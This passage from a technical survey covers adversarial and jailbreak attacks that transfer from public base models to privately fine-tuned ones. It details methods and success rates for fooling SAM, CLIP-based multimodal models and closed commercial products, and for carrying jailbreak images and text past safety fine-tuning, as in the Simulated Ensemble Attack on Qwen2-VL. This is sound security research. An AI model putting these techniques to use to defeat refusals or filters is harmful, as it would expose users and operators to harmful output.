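Two new targets are more informative about the gradient deviation. One is SAM-Road, which maps road networks from aerial images and appears to be the only model in the study whose owner retrained the whole encoder. Its recall, the share of the true road network it found, fell from 67.9 percent to 34.1 percent under the momentum attack, 23.0 percent under Xia and colleagues' attack and 20.0 percent under the new attack. Full retraining did not protect SAM-Road, though this is only one model.

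The other target, Grounded SAM, pairs SAM with a separate model that finds objects from a text description. It appears to use SAM's encoder unchanged, so there should be no deviation from fine-tuning to correct. The momentum attack lowered its score by less than a fifth, from 51.3 to 42.1, while Xia and colleagues' attack lowered it to 32.8. Part of the system's resistance probably comes from the object-finding model. But the extra damage from Xia and colleagues' attack can't come from correcting for fine-tuning, so their additions must also strengthen the attack in some other way.

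*SAM2-Adapter* (2024) rebuilt the shadow, camouflage and medical models on SAM2, Meta's successor to SAM, which also handles video. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) reports that existing attacks do not work equally well on SAM and SAM2, and treats transfer from SAM2 to other segmentation systems as an open question. An attacker may therefore need to know whether the owner fine-tuned SAM or SAM2.

SAM3 takes a written phrase and outlines everything in the picture that matches it. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, turned several older attacks into universal patterns with a budget of 8/255 and optimised each directly on SAM3. Without an attack, SAM3's average precision over five datasets was 59.43. The region attack left it at 58.46, the noise-corrected attack cut it to 21.76, and a new attack designed for SAM3 cut it to 18.73. Shen and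 colleagues designed the region attack for one chosen part of one picture, so testing it as a single pattern for all pictures was unfair.

The new pattern also worked on SAM3.1, a later release, with no further optimisation, and reduced its average precision from 45.75 to 13.66. Wang, Zhang and Yang then tested a change closer to an owner's fine-tuning. They froze SAM3's encoders and retrained only its final parts on both clean and attacked images. Average precision under the original pattern rose by only about two points, to 20.84. A pattern optimised against the retrained model was weaker, leaving average precision at 32.28. An attacker would keep using the original pattern, so 20.84 is the better estimate of average precision under attack after retraining.

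## CLIP as a shared vision encoder in multimodal language models

The specialised versions of SAM combine a public image encoder with a small private decoder. A *multimodal language model*, which takes a picture and a written request and answers in text, combines such an encoder with a whole language model, so the private part can be many times larger than the public one. Attackers may also want more than a wrong label, such as instructions that the model should refuse to give.

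### One public part in many products

A typical multimodal model, as *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) describes it, has three parts. A vision encoder $E$ turns the picture into a feature vector for each patch. A *projector* $P$, usually a small network, converts these vectors into the kind that the language model uses for words. The language model $L$ then processes the converted vectors together with the request $q$ and writes the answer:

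$$F(x,q)=L\big(P(E(x)),\,q\big).$$

Here the encoder is the base model. The delta is the projector, the language model and any changes the developer made to the encoder. The language model may itself be a fine-tuned version of a public one.

The best-known encoder is OpenAI's CLIP. According to *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and training gives an image and its own caption similar features. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss is

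$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right],$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ is a scaling number that training adjusts along with the two networks. The first term rewards the network for picking out the right caption for each image, and the second for picking out the right image for each caption. The image network's features therefore already correspond to things people describe in words, which suits a language model.

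*FineViT* (2026) notes that early multimodal models mostly used CLIP unmodified. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) lists the components of many open models. BLIP-2, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2 use different language models, but each has versions that use the same CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14.

Many later multimodal language models use SigLIP instead of CLIP. SigLIP is Google's variant of CLIP, and its loss scores each image and caption pair separately (*Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025)). *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares encoders on eleven benchmarks with the language model held fixed, and SigLIP's successor, SigLIP 2, scored higher than CLIP. The best version of SigLIP 2 averaged 54.97, compared with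 49.76 for CLIP ViT-L/14. At CLIP's image size, SigLIP 2 still averaged 53.12.

Some developers also alter the encoder. *VideoLLaMA 3* (2025) compared three public encoders, chose SigLIP, and adapted it to images of varying sizes. An attacker must therefore now consider several candidate encoders, and the one in the target model may no longer have its public weights.

### Disrupting what the model sees

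Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, attacked more than 20 models built on CLIP using only a public CLIP image encoder. They sent the target models no queries and changed each colour value by at most 8/255. Like Zheng and colleagues' Downstream Transfer Attack, their attack turns the features of each patch away from their original direction, but it does so in every layer instead of a chosen few. The attacker doesn't know which part of the image matters for the target's task, so the attack disturbs all of it.

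Hu and colleagues built attacks on two CLIP encoders, the transformer ViT-B/16 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-L. The table gives results for seven of their tests. Segmentation scores measure how much predicted regions overlap the true ones. In the detection score, a predicted box is correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half. CIDEr compares a caption with captions written by people and can exceed 100.

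| Task and target model | Target's CLIP encoder | No attack | Attack built on ViT-B/16 | Attack built on ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, SAN | ViT-B | 54.07 | 6.13 | 30.81 |
| Segmentation, ZSSeg-BL | ViT-B | 46.92 | 8.26 | 6.31 |
| Segmentation, FC-CLIP | ConvNeXt-L | 56.99 | 24.80 | 0.93 |
| Detection, Detic (classes seen in training) | ViT-B/16 | 51.10 | 20.12 | 15.37 |
| Captioning, CapDec (CIDEr) | ResNet-50x4 | 92.4 | 40.6 | 29.7 |
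| Captioning, LLaVA (CIDEr) | ViT-L/14 | 106.9 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
| Answering questions, LLaVA (accuracy) | ViT-L/14 | 54.1 | 37.6 | 50.2 |

Hu and colleagues also attacked SAN and DeOP, another segmentation model, directly through their own training losses. This left SAN with a score of 7.12 and DeOP with 4.57, compared with 6.13 and 5.69 for the attack built on public ViT-B/16. The attacker lost almost nothing by not having the two models. (The direct attack was not the strongest possible, since someone with full access could also attack the features.)

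Attacks were usually stronger when the attacker's encoder matched the target's, as with SAN and FC-CLIP. But ConvNeXt-L did more damage than the matching ViT-B/16 to the segmentation models ZSSeg-BL and ZegFormer. The same was true of all five detectors that Hu and colleagues list as using ViT-B/16. An attack may work nearly as well even if the attacker picks the wrong version of CLIP.

Hu and colleagues attribute the attacks' transfer to the CLIP training that the two encoders share. Attacks built on encoders of the same design but trained on class labels transferred much less well. The attacker therefore needs an encoder trained in a similar way, and the exact weights matter less than they did for the frozen encoders of 2018.

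The attack hurt detectors most on classes absent from their training data, where they rely most on what CLIP learned. With the best attack, performance fell on average to 14 percent of normal on those classes and 29 percent on the others. Question answering suffered least, at 67 percent of normal. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models often guess the answer from the wording of the question, which would let the language model compensate for an image it can no longer interpret.

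Changing the encoder's weights can weaken attacks built on public CLIP. *VEAttack* (2025) used the adapted encoders of two multimodal models, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, to build attacks on other models. These mostly failed, which the paper attributes to adaptation having moved both encoders' features far from CLIP's. This evidence is indirect because the attacks went from the adapted encoders to other models, not from public CLIP to the adapted ones. Retraining the encoder on adversarial examples had a larger effect in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), where attacks built on ordinary CLIP succeeded 35.0 percent of the time against a model that used it and at most 0.6 percent of the time against models with retrained encoders.

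### Jailbreak images that failed to transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for a single image that would make a model comply with many different harmful requests, and tested whether the image also worked on other models. They used more than 40 open multimodal models, 18 of which they built themselves. The models had three kinds of encoder (CLIP, SigLIP, and SigLIP combined with DINOv2) and a range of language models, including Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma.

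The attacker starts from random noise or a photograph and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent to make the attacked model as likely as possible to give harmful answers to a set of requests. The final image doesn't have to resemble the starting one. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, judged how harmful and useful the answers were.

The researchers optimised images against 30 models, one model at a time. Each image worked on the model it was optimised on, but none worked on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. Images optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, so adding models did little to push the image towards a weakness that all models share.

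Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A text attack that chooses 20 words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary has roughly $10^{100}$ possibilities, while their images, at 512 by 512 pixels with three colour channels, have about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$. With so many ways to defeat one model, or eight, the optimiser can succeed without finding one that would also defeat a ninth.

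An earlier study by Niu and colleagues reported that jailbreak images transfer between open models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the study counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, including nonsense, and did not report success rates without an attack. When they sent one of the study's published examples to LLaVA without the image, the answer was almost the same.

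#### Exceptions among near-identical models

Schaeffer and colleagues found that image attacks transferred only between models that were almost copies of each other. In one test, four models started from the same CLIP encoder, the same Vicuna language model and a projector with the same random weights, but three had extra training data. An image optimised on the fourth raised the judge's score on those three from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with about 87.5 percent on the fourth itself.

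In another test, an image was optimised on a model after one pass through its training data, then tried on the same model after further training. The effect faded steadily. After three passes the score was about 40 percent, not far above the 30 percent without an attack.

The attack did not transfer between one pair of closely related models. Training had updated the attacked model's projector and language model together. The target's training had first updated only the projector, then both, which amounts to starting joint training from a different projector.

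Images optimised on all eight of a target's near-copies did transfer, and scored close to the maximum except on the model with the two-step training. A real attacker would not normally have eight near-copies of a private model, but could make some by fine-tuning a public one. A later attack on private versions of Qwen2-VL uses this idea.

### Does the private language part explain the difference?

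Hu and colleagues fooled many models through a shared encoder, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues could not jailbreak another model that had the same encoder. The results probably differ because an attacker needs only the shared encoder to disrupt a model's processing of an image, but also needs the private language part to make the model give a long answer of the attacker's choice.

The argument that explained the 2018 attack on face recognition supports the first half. If an altered picture has exactly the same encoder features as another picture $x_t$, the model answers every request about the two pictures in the same way, whatever the projector and language model are. But the attacker can then get only answers that the model would give to $x_t$. A jailbreak needs an answer that the model would not give to an ordinary picture, so the attacker has to produce unusual features, and their effect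 depends on the private part of the model.

This can happen even if the language model is also shared. For example, suppose an encoder computes two features, $a$ and $b$, and $b$ is zero for every ordinary picture. Two makers connect this encoder to identical language models through projectors that pass on a single number, $a+2b$ in one product and $a-2b$ in the other. The two products therefore behave identically on ordinary pictures. If a cat has $a=1$ and a dog has $a=-1$, an attacker who alters a picture of a cat to change $a$ from 1 to $-1$ makes both products describe a dog.

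Now suppose the language model stops refusing only when the number reaches 5, which no ordinary picture produces. Starting from the cat, the attacker can raise $b$ to 2, which gives $1+4=5$ in the first product. The same picture gives $1-4=-3$ in the second, so the jailbreak fails there. Raising $a$ to 5 would work on both, but that change is twice as large, and an attacker who optimises against only the first product has no reason to choose it.

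Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, tested whether the projector is the obstacle to transferring attacks between models. They gave open models the same pictures and found that no two had similar features after the projector. They then skipped the encoder and projector, and optimised the projector's output directly against the language model. These attacks did transfer to other models, so the language models were similar enough for transfer and the projectors were the obstacle. A real attacker can't use this method, because a user can send a picture but can't insert features after the projector.

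Gupta and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the argument. Suppose two networks compute the same function, but the second stores its internal vectors in a rotated form. A change to the input has the same effect on both. When the same change is made directly to the internal vectors of both, its effect on the second is its effect on the first multiplied by $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is a random angle. With $H$ numbers in the vector, the average size of this factor is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, or 1.2 percent for $H=4096$, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so this illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict any transfer rate.

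Schaeffer and colleagues also tested language models alone. They fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved 13 versions along the way. The internal vectors of any two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models that different developers had built separately. Attacks on the internal vectors of one version consistently worked on the others, but almost never between separately built models. An owner who fine-tunes a complete public multimodal model also inherits its projector, and so loses much of the protection that Schaeffer and colleagues observed.

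The private part that blocked the jailbreaks didn't have to be the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer even between models with the same encoder and language model, so differences in the projector, the smallest of the three parts, may be enough to prevent transfer.

Jailbreak images can sometimes transfer between models, however. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) restricted the patterns that the image could contain, to make it less dependent on any one model. They optimised a single image on Qwen2-VL and tried it on five other open models, some from unrelated families. On one set of harmful requests, the average success rate was 52.19 percent, compared with 5.96 percent without an attack. On three small commercial models (GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), it was 32.26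 percent, compared with 20.00 percent. This gain was only 12 points, and the researchers had removed the most harmful requests from the test. Schaeffer and colleagues had warned that a better optimisation method might change their result.

### Making closed commercial models describe another picture

The strongest results on commercial products come from attacks on the model's image input. The attacker chooses a target picture and alters a source picture until several public encoders produce similar features for both. This is the feature matching of 2018 with several encoders instead of one. The attack succeeds if the commercial model describes the altered picture as if it were the target. The language model works normally throughout, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about it.

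*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claims in its title over 90 percent success against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Its attack, M-Attack, used only three public CLIP encoders. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also uses three CLIP encoders and tests its attack on 15 models.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) added DINOv2 and a small open multimodal model, InternVL3-1B, to the three CLIP encoders. The attack matches the features of parts of the picture as well as of the whole, and varies brightness and colour during the optimisation. It can change each colour value by up to 16/255, twice the limit that Hu and colleagues set. Each target model described both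 the altered picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.5 or more counted as a success.

On 1,000 pairs of pictures, the attack succeeded 75.0 percent of the time on average against six commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The best earlier attack reached 58.9 percent, and M-Attack reached 34.8 percent. Two older methods succeeded less than 1 percent of the time, so the rating rule seldom counts unrelated descriptions as a match.

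In August 2026 the researchers repeated the test on five newer models, and the average was 66.7 percent, ranging from 55.7 percent on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2 percent on Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 75.6 percent on Claude Opus 5. The lower average is probably the better guide to what an attacker would achieve without queries, because Jia and colleagues had chosen the attack's settings by trying them on the six earlier models. In those trials, which used 100 pairs of pictures, the final version reached 85.5 percent.

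Cleaning up images before the model processed them made the attack somewhat less successful. Across the six earlier models, again with 100 pairs, JPEG compression reduced the success rate from 85.5 to 80.3 percent, and the best of six methods reduced it to 58.7 percent. The attack on Meta's SAM website may have failed in part because the site processed uploaded images, but compression alone would have done little to stop the attack on these six models.

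Success also depends heavily on how closely the descriptions must match. At a similarity threshold of 0.8, the attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded 54.3 percent of the time on GPT-4o and 17.7 percent on GPT-5.4. M-Attack reached 22.4 percent on GPT-4o at the same threshold. Many of the successes at 0.5 are therefore descriptions that only loosely match, which might be enough to mislead a content filter but not to make a model report a particular detail.

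#### Was the encoder known to be shared?

The attackers in these studies did not know which encoders the commercial models contained. Jia and colleagues describe the encoders and internal representations of closed models as hard to access or even approximate, and *Grounding-Driven Attack* also assumes an attacker who doesn't know the victim's encoder. The attacks' success shows that public encoders are good surrogates for closed products, but not that any of those products contains CLIP. The similarity between public and closed models may come from their training, as it apparently did when Hu and colleagues attacked models whose encoders differed from their own.

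Tests on open models, whose encoders are known, suggest how much a shared encoder helps an attacker. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studies attacks on multimodal agents that have to respect price limits. The attacks succeeded 82 percent of the time when the target used the same encoder as the attacker, CLIP ViT-L/14. They succeeded 52 percent of the time against EVA-CLIP, a larger relative of CLIP, 45 percent against SigLIP, and 39 percent against InternViT, an encoder outside the CLIP family. The paper presents these rounded figures as preliminary. If they hold up, a shared encoder roughly doubles the success rate, but attacks made with a different encoder still succeed more than a third of the time.

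In the same study's attacks on GPT-4o, a closed product with an unknown encoder, combining two open multimodal models as surrogates helped far more than choosing the better of the two. The attack succeeded 13 percent of the time with one model and 16 percent with the other, but 41 percent with both. Adding two more models raised this only to 45 percent.

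## Qwen2-VL: jailbreak images carried to private fine-tuned versions

An owner who fine-tunes a complete public multimodal model starts with its encoder, projector and language model already joined, so the fine-tuned model may be similar enough to the public one for jailbreak images to transfer, as they did between near-copies. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Wang and colleagues of 2018, tested how similar the models need to be. They used the 2-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2-VL, an open multimodal model from Alibaba.

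Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the base model but only no-box access to the derivative, a setting they call grey-box. The attacker wants a single image that makes many derivatives comply with many harmful requests.

Schaeffer and colleagues got the best transfer by attacking several near-copies of the target at once. Wang and colleagues imitate these near-copies by randomly perturbing the weights of the base model's vision encoder while they build the image, so that the image has to work despite the perturbations. They also extend each harmful request with text that steers the model towards agreeing.

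### Which part the owner retrained

For the main test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL to be safer, using 3,927 training examples that include written-out reasoning about safety. They made four derivatives of each model size. They retrained the language model in all four, and froze the vision encoder and projector in one, retrained only the encoder in another, only the projector in a third, and both in the last.

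They then sent each derivative 520 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the agreeing phrase the attack aimed for and no typical refusal keyword. The table gives success rates in percent for the 7B model. The "ordinary" images come from a standard gradient attack on the base model, without the weight disturbance or the added text.

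| Attack | Base model | Language model retrained | Language model and projector | Language model and vision encoder | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added text, no attack image | 15.00 | 2.31 | 1.54 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Ordinary image, budget 16/255 | 84.68 | 41.15 | 42.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary image, budget 32/255 | 96.86 | 53.53 | 52.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary image, budget 64/255 | 97.18 | 70.83 | 65.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
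| Ordinary image, no limit | 98.78 | 43.14 | 46.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Simulated Ensemble Attack | 99.68 | 93.08 | 92.63 | 89.23 | 86.54 |

Ordinary images kept much of their effect when the vision encoder stayed the same and lost all of it when the encoder changed. The same was true of the 2B model, where success rates were between 24 and 52 percent for derivatives with a frozen encoder and 0.00 percent for the others.

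Retraining the projector changed the success of ordinary images on the 7B model by less than six points. The projector was the obstacle in Gupta and colleagues' tests on separately built models. Here, the private model's projector started from the public one, and further training evidently didn't change it enough to matter.

The zeros are more surprising, because attacks that only disrupt an encoder's features often still work after full fine-tuning, as they did against SAM-Road and most of Ban and Dong's derivatives. A jailbreak depends on more specific features than a disruption does, so a modest change in the encoder may be enough to make it fail.

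The safety training may also have contributed. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the fully retrained 7B model identifies an ordinary attack image as malicious and refuses. Such a model may have learned to treat strange pictures as suspicious as well as to process them differently. The study doesn't test ordinary attack images on their own against a model whose owner retrained the encoder for another purpose, which would have helped to separate the two causes.

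Allowing larger changes to the image did not reliably improve transfer. On the 7B derivatives with a frozen encoder, ordinary images worked best at a budget of 64/255 and worse with no limit, although the unlimited image was the strongest on the base model. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' suggestion that optimizing an image with too few constraints exploits a weakness peculiar to one model. On the 2B derivatives, however, the unlimited image transferred best.

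The Simulated Ensemble Attack's success rate fell only about 13 points from the base model to the fully retrained 7B derivative, and about 3 points for the 2B model. Some of the test requests were not new to the attack, because Wang and colleagues built the image using 50 requests from the same collection, but this can't explain much of the result. A rate of 86.54 percent is 450 of 520 requests, so even if all 50 succeeded, the attack still worked on 400 of the other 470, or 85 percent.

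### What the image does and what the text does

The large gap between the last row of the table and the ordinary images is partly due to the added text, which the ordinary images lacked. Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by removing one part of the attack at a time. They tested two fully retrained 7B models, the safety-tuned one and another trained on OmniAlign-V, a general-purpose collection of 205,000 questions and answers about images.

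| Attack on the fully retrained 7B model | Safety fine-tuning | General-purpose fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Without the weight disturbance | 1.92% | 26.35% |
| Without the added text | 17.69% | 52.50% |
| Both | 86.54% | 91.15% |

On the safety-tuned model, the text alone succeeded on 10 of 520 requests (1.92 percent), and adding an image built without the disturbance did not raise that rate. The attack therefore needs the disturbance. Without any text, the disturbance raised the image's success rate from zero to 17.69 percent, which is the best measure of how much the image achieves alone. The other 69 points of the attack's success rate appear only when the attacker uses the image and the text together.

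Part of that combined effect comes from how the study measures success. The added text tells the model to begin with an agreeing phrase, and a response counts as a success only if it contains that phrase. Without the text, a model that has stopped refusing but answers in its own words therefore counts as a failure, though it would count as a success with the text. The text alone almost never worked on the safety-tuned models, so the image must be weakening their refusals, but the 17.69 percent figure probably understates how often it does.

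The weight disturbance is meant to simulate unknown changes to the vision encoder. But the full attack also did much better than ordinary images (93.08 percent against 41 to 71 percent) on the derivative whose owner had retrained only the language model, leaving the encoder identical to the public one. The gain there must come from the added text, or from the disturbance making the image less dependent on exact weights in general. Xia and colleagues' noise correction similarly strengthened an attack on Grounded SAM, which appears to use an unchanged encoder. Wang and colleagues tested removing each component of the attack only on the fully retrained models, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

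### Inherited weakness and safety lost in fine-tuning

A jailbreak can succeed on a derivative because the derivative kept the base model's weakness, but it can also succeed without any transfer, because fine-tuning made the derivative less likely to refuse. To tell these cases apart, Wang and colleagues also counted every answer that wasn't a refusal, whether or not it contained the agreeing phrase. They report this count for the 7B base model and for a derivative whose language model they had retrained on the general-purpose collection.

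| Attack | Base: agreeing phrase | Base: no refusal | Derivative: agreeing phrase | Derivative: no refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0.38% | n/a | 45.38% |
| Ordinary image, 16/255 | 84.68% | 96.79% | 3.53% | 91.03% |
| Ordinary image, 32/255 | 96.86% | 99.10% | 29.62% | 88.78% |
| Ordinary image, 64/255 | 97.18% | 99.87% | 35.38% | 90.26% |
| Ordinary image, no limit | 98.78% | 99.04% | 13.72% | 75.77% |
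| Simulated Ensemble Attack | 99.68% | 99.68% | 99.42% | 99.42% |

Without an attack, the base model failed to refuse 2 of the 520 requests, while the derivative failed to refuse 236, almost half. The derivative's training data was not designed to weaken safety, but Wang and colleagues point to earlier work, which also found that ordinary fine-tuning can undo much of a model's safety training.

Counting every non-refusal as a successful jailbreak would therefore give the ordinary image at 16/255 a success rate of 91.03 percent, but half of those non-refusals would have occurred without the image. The stricter measure gives 3.53 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude from this gap that most of the apparent successes come from the general loss of safety and not from the image.

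Their figures suggest that the image did more than that. Without an attack, the derivative refused 284 requests. For the non-refusal rate to reach 91.03 percent, the image must have turned at least 237 of those refusals, about five out of six, into other answers. It rarely produced the exact phrase it was optimised for, perhaps because the derivative had learned a different style of answering, but it still affected whether the derivative refused. However, the study reports no test with a meaningless picture, so it can't rule out that the derivative had become so unsteady that any odd image would reduce its refusals. In that case, the effect wouldn't be an inherited weakness either.

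For the Simulated Ensemble Attack, the two measures agree at 99.42 percent. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack steers the model precisely and doesn't merely exploit weakened refusals. This is weak support, because the added text requests the phrase, and a model that had become too compliant would supply it. Wang and colleagues don't report how the text alone performs on this fine-tuned version.

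The safety-tuned models give better evidence of inheritance, because their training was meant to strengthen refusals and the text alone almost always failed on them. But Wang and colleagues don't report these models' non-refusal rates without an attack. The best available baseline for the 86.54 percent is the 1.92 percent for text alone, which counts only responses that used the agreeing phrase and leaves out any other answers.

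### A test without the added text

Wang and colleagues ran another test that used neither the keywords nor the added text. They had the fully retrained, safety-tuned 7B model continue 1,225 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentences that tend to provoke offensive continuations. Two automatic classifiers, Perspective API and Detoxify, scored the continuations on six attributes, including profanity, threats and insults. A continuation counted as toxic if any attribute scored above 0.5.

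| Image shown to the model | Toxic by Perspective API | Toxic by Detoxify |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 15.11% | 5.35% |
| Ordinary attack image, 16/255 | 11.10% | 4.26% |
| Ordinary attack image, no limit | 8.18% | 0.92% |
| Simulated Ensemble Attack | 58.18% | 49.46% |

The attack image roughly quadrupled the share of toxic outputs according to one classifier and raised it ninefold according to the other, even though the model's makers had just trained it to be safer. The attack added no text, so the effect must come from the image. This is the study's strongest evidence that a weakness of the public model survives full retraining.

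The test measures offensive language, not whether the model gives useful help with a dangerous request. It also favoured the attack, because Wang and colleagues had optimised the image partly to make the base model produce hateful and violent sentences. Most of the rise was in profanity (from 11.77 to 46.33 percent) and general toxicity (from 5.43 to 52.25 percent), while threats rose from 0.25 to 3.01 percent.

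The model was less toxic with ordinary images than with no attack, and its continuations became less toxic as the allowed strength of the images increased. This supports the idea that the safety-tuned model had become cautious about unusual pictures. Such caution may also account for some of the zeros in the jailbreak test.

### How much the success rates prove

The keyword rule does not test whether the answers were harmful. It would count an answer that opened with the agreeing phrase, repeated the request and then said something vague, wrong or harmless. Wang and colleagues require both the phrase and the absence of a refusal, which is stricter than the rule in Niu and colleagues' study that Schaeffer and colleagues had criticised, but the added text makes the model more likely to produce the phrase. Their printed example does contain harmful instructions. The figure of 86.54 percent is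 best read as the share of requests on which the model stopped refusing, and the share with usable harmful content is probably lower.

The successful images also have no perturbation budget. Wang and colleagues start from random noise and let every pixel take any value, so the result needn't look like a photograph. This doesn't hinder a user who uploads the image to get a harmful answer, but it matters if the attacker wants to hide the jailbreak in a picture that someone else will pass to an assistant, or if the owner screens uploads for abnormal images. Ordinary images with a budget of 16/255 worked on the base model 84.68 percent of the time, so jailbreaks are possible under a budget, but the study gives no results for the full attack under one.

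The researchers also ran every derivative themselves. A deployed product may process uploads, add its own instructions to the user's request, or filter the model's answers, and any of these could weaken the attack.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuning data was small (at most 205,000 examples) compared with the millions that a company may use to specialise a model. The full attack did slightly better on the model trained with 205,000 general examples than on the one trained with 3,927 safety examples, so more data did not mean more protection in this study. Because the two datasets also differ in content, and only the safety data taught the model to refuse, the effect of a larger delta remains unknown.

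### Reach beyond the one base model

Images built on Qwen2-VL transferred poorly to GPT-4o and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family. Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences in architecture and pretraining. This explanation fits the design of the attack, which searches for an image that works throughout a small region around the base model's weights. A separately pretrained successor lies far outside that region. The poor transfer is also evidence that the attack works on fine-tuned versions because of the weights they inherit. An image that exploited a general weakness of multimodal models should have had more effect on Qwen2.5-VL. An attacker therefore needs to know which Qwen model a product was built on, not just that it was built on one.

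In another version of the study's abstract, Wang and colleagues report that the method generalises to Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. This probably means that an attacker can build a new image on each newer base and use it against that base's own derivatives, which would not contradict the failure just described. All of these models still belong to one family from one developer.

Cui and colleagues also built their image on Qwen2-VL, but restricted the image's patterns instead of perturbing the model's weights. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods on the same privately fine-tuned models, so it isn't clear whether an attacker who knows the exact base model gains more from simulating fine-tuning or from looking for a pattern that works on models in general.

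The evidence for the Simulated Ensemble Attack on images comes from its inventors. Promptfoo, a company that sells security testing for language models, lists the study in its *LLM Security Database* as a preprint whose findings nobody has independently verified. The method was much less successful when researchers adapted it to text-only chat models.

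## Text jailbreaks carried from eight open chat models to their fine-tuned versions

The attack on Qwen2-VL could set every pixel of an image, but an attacker who can only send text has to choose among existing words and so has much less freedom. Tan and colleagues adapted the Simulated Ensemble Attack to text by disturbing the base model's weights while searching over wordings. The resulting jailbreaks worked on derivatives of eight chat models only 25 percent of the time on average. A method the team designed specifically for text worked about three times as often.

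### Earlier attacks on text classifiers

Research on these attacks against text models began with classifiers, where the attacker only needs to cause a wrong label. In *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, Pal and Tople (2020) attacked private classifiers built on two public models: GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector, and BERT, which computes a vector for a whole sentence. Their attacker has the base model and can send the private classifier a limited number of texts. The attacker looks for *unintended features*, which are properties of a text that affect the classifier's output but have little to do with its task.

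For the GloVe classifiers, the attacker estimates how strongly each word pushes a text towards a class, then uses these scores and GloVe's vectors to choose words to change. The attack succeeded 97 percent of the time on film reviews, 80 percent on fake news, 75 percent on newsgroup posts with six classes, and 41 percent on newsgroup posts with twenty. With BERT, shortening real news articles made the classifier label 78 percent of them fake. Neither fine-tuning the base nor training on adversarial examples stopped the attacks.

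Pal and Tople infer that a public base makes a classifier easier to fool, because their attacks did better than earlier attacks on classifiers built without one. But the attacks differed as well as the classifiers, so the public base may not explain the result. A classifier may also learn some unintended features from its owner's data. For example, if the fake articles in a training set are shorter than the real ones, a classifier can learn to rely on length whichever base it started from.

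In *LinkPrompt* (Xu and Wang, 2024), the attacker has no contact with the private classifier. The base is RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT that predicts missing words. The owner fine-tunes it on a few labelled examples to classify a text by filling in a blank, so that "good" after a film review means the review is positive. This reuses the base's word-predicting layer, so the delta contains no new head.

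The attacker optimises a short string of words on public text until the base model can no longer predict missing words near it, then adds the string to any input. Strings from AToP, a 2022 attack, had already carried over to fine-tuned classifiers, and Xu and Wang made the strings read more naturally. Their best setting changed more than 70 percent of the classifier's correct answers on each of six tasks, and nearly all of them on three. An attacker without access to the classifier could not have known which setting was best. Strings of the same length built on RoBERTa also changed 37 to 61 percent of correct answers from classifiers built on BERT, so part of the weakness was not specific to the base model.

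### Forty fine-tuned chat models

A jailbreak must make the model write a coherent harmful answer, so disrupting its output is not enough. Tan and colleagues tested jailbreaks on fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models, which their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests: Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion weights), Llama 3, DeepSeek, Qwen, Qwen2.5, Gemma and Baichuan2 (7 or 8 billion each). They fine-tuned each model on five public datasets, two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics, which gave forty derivatives. The attacker had no-box access to the derivative under attack.

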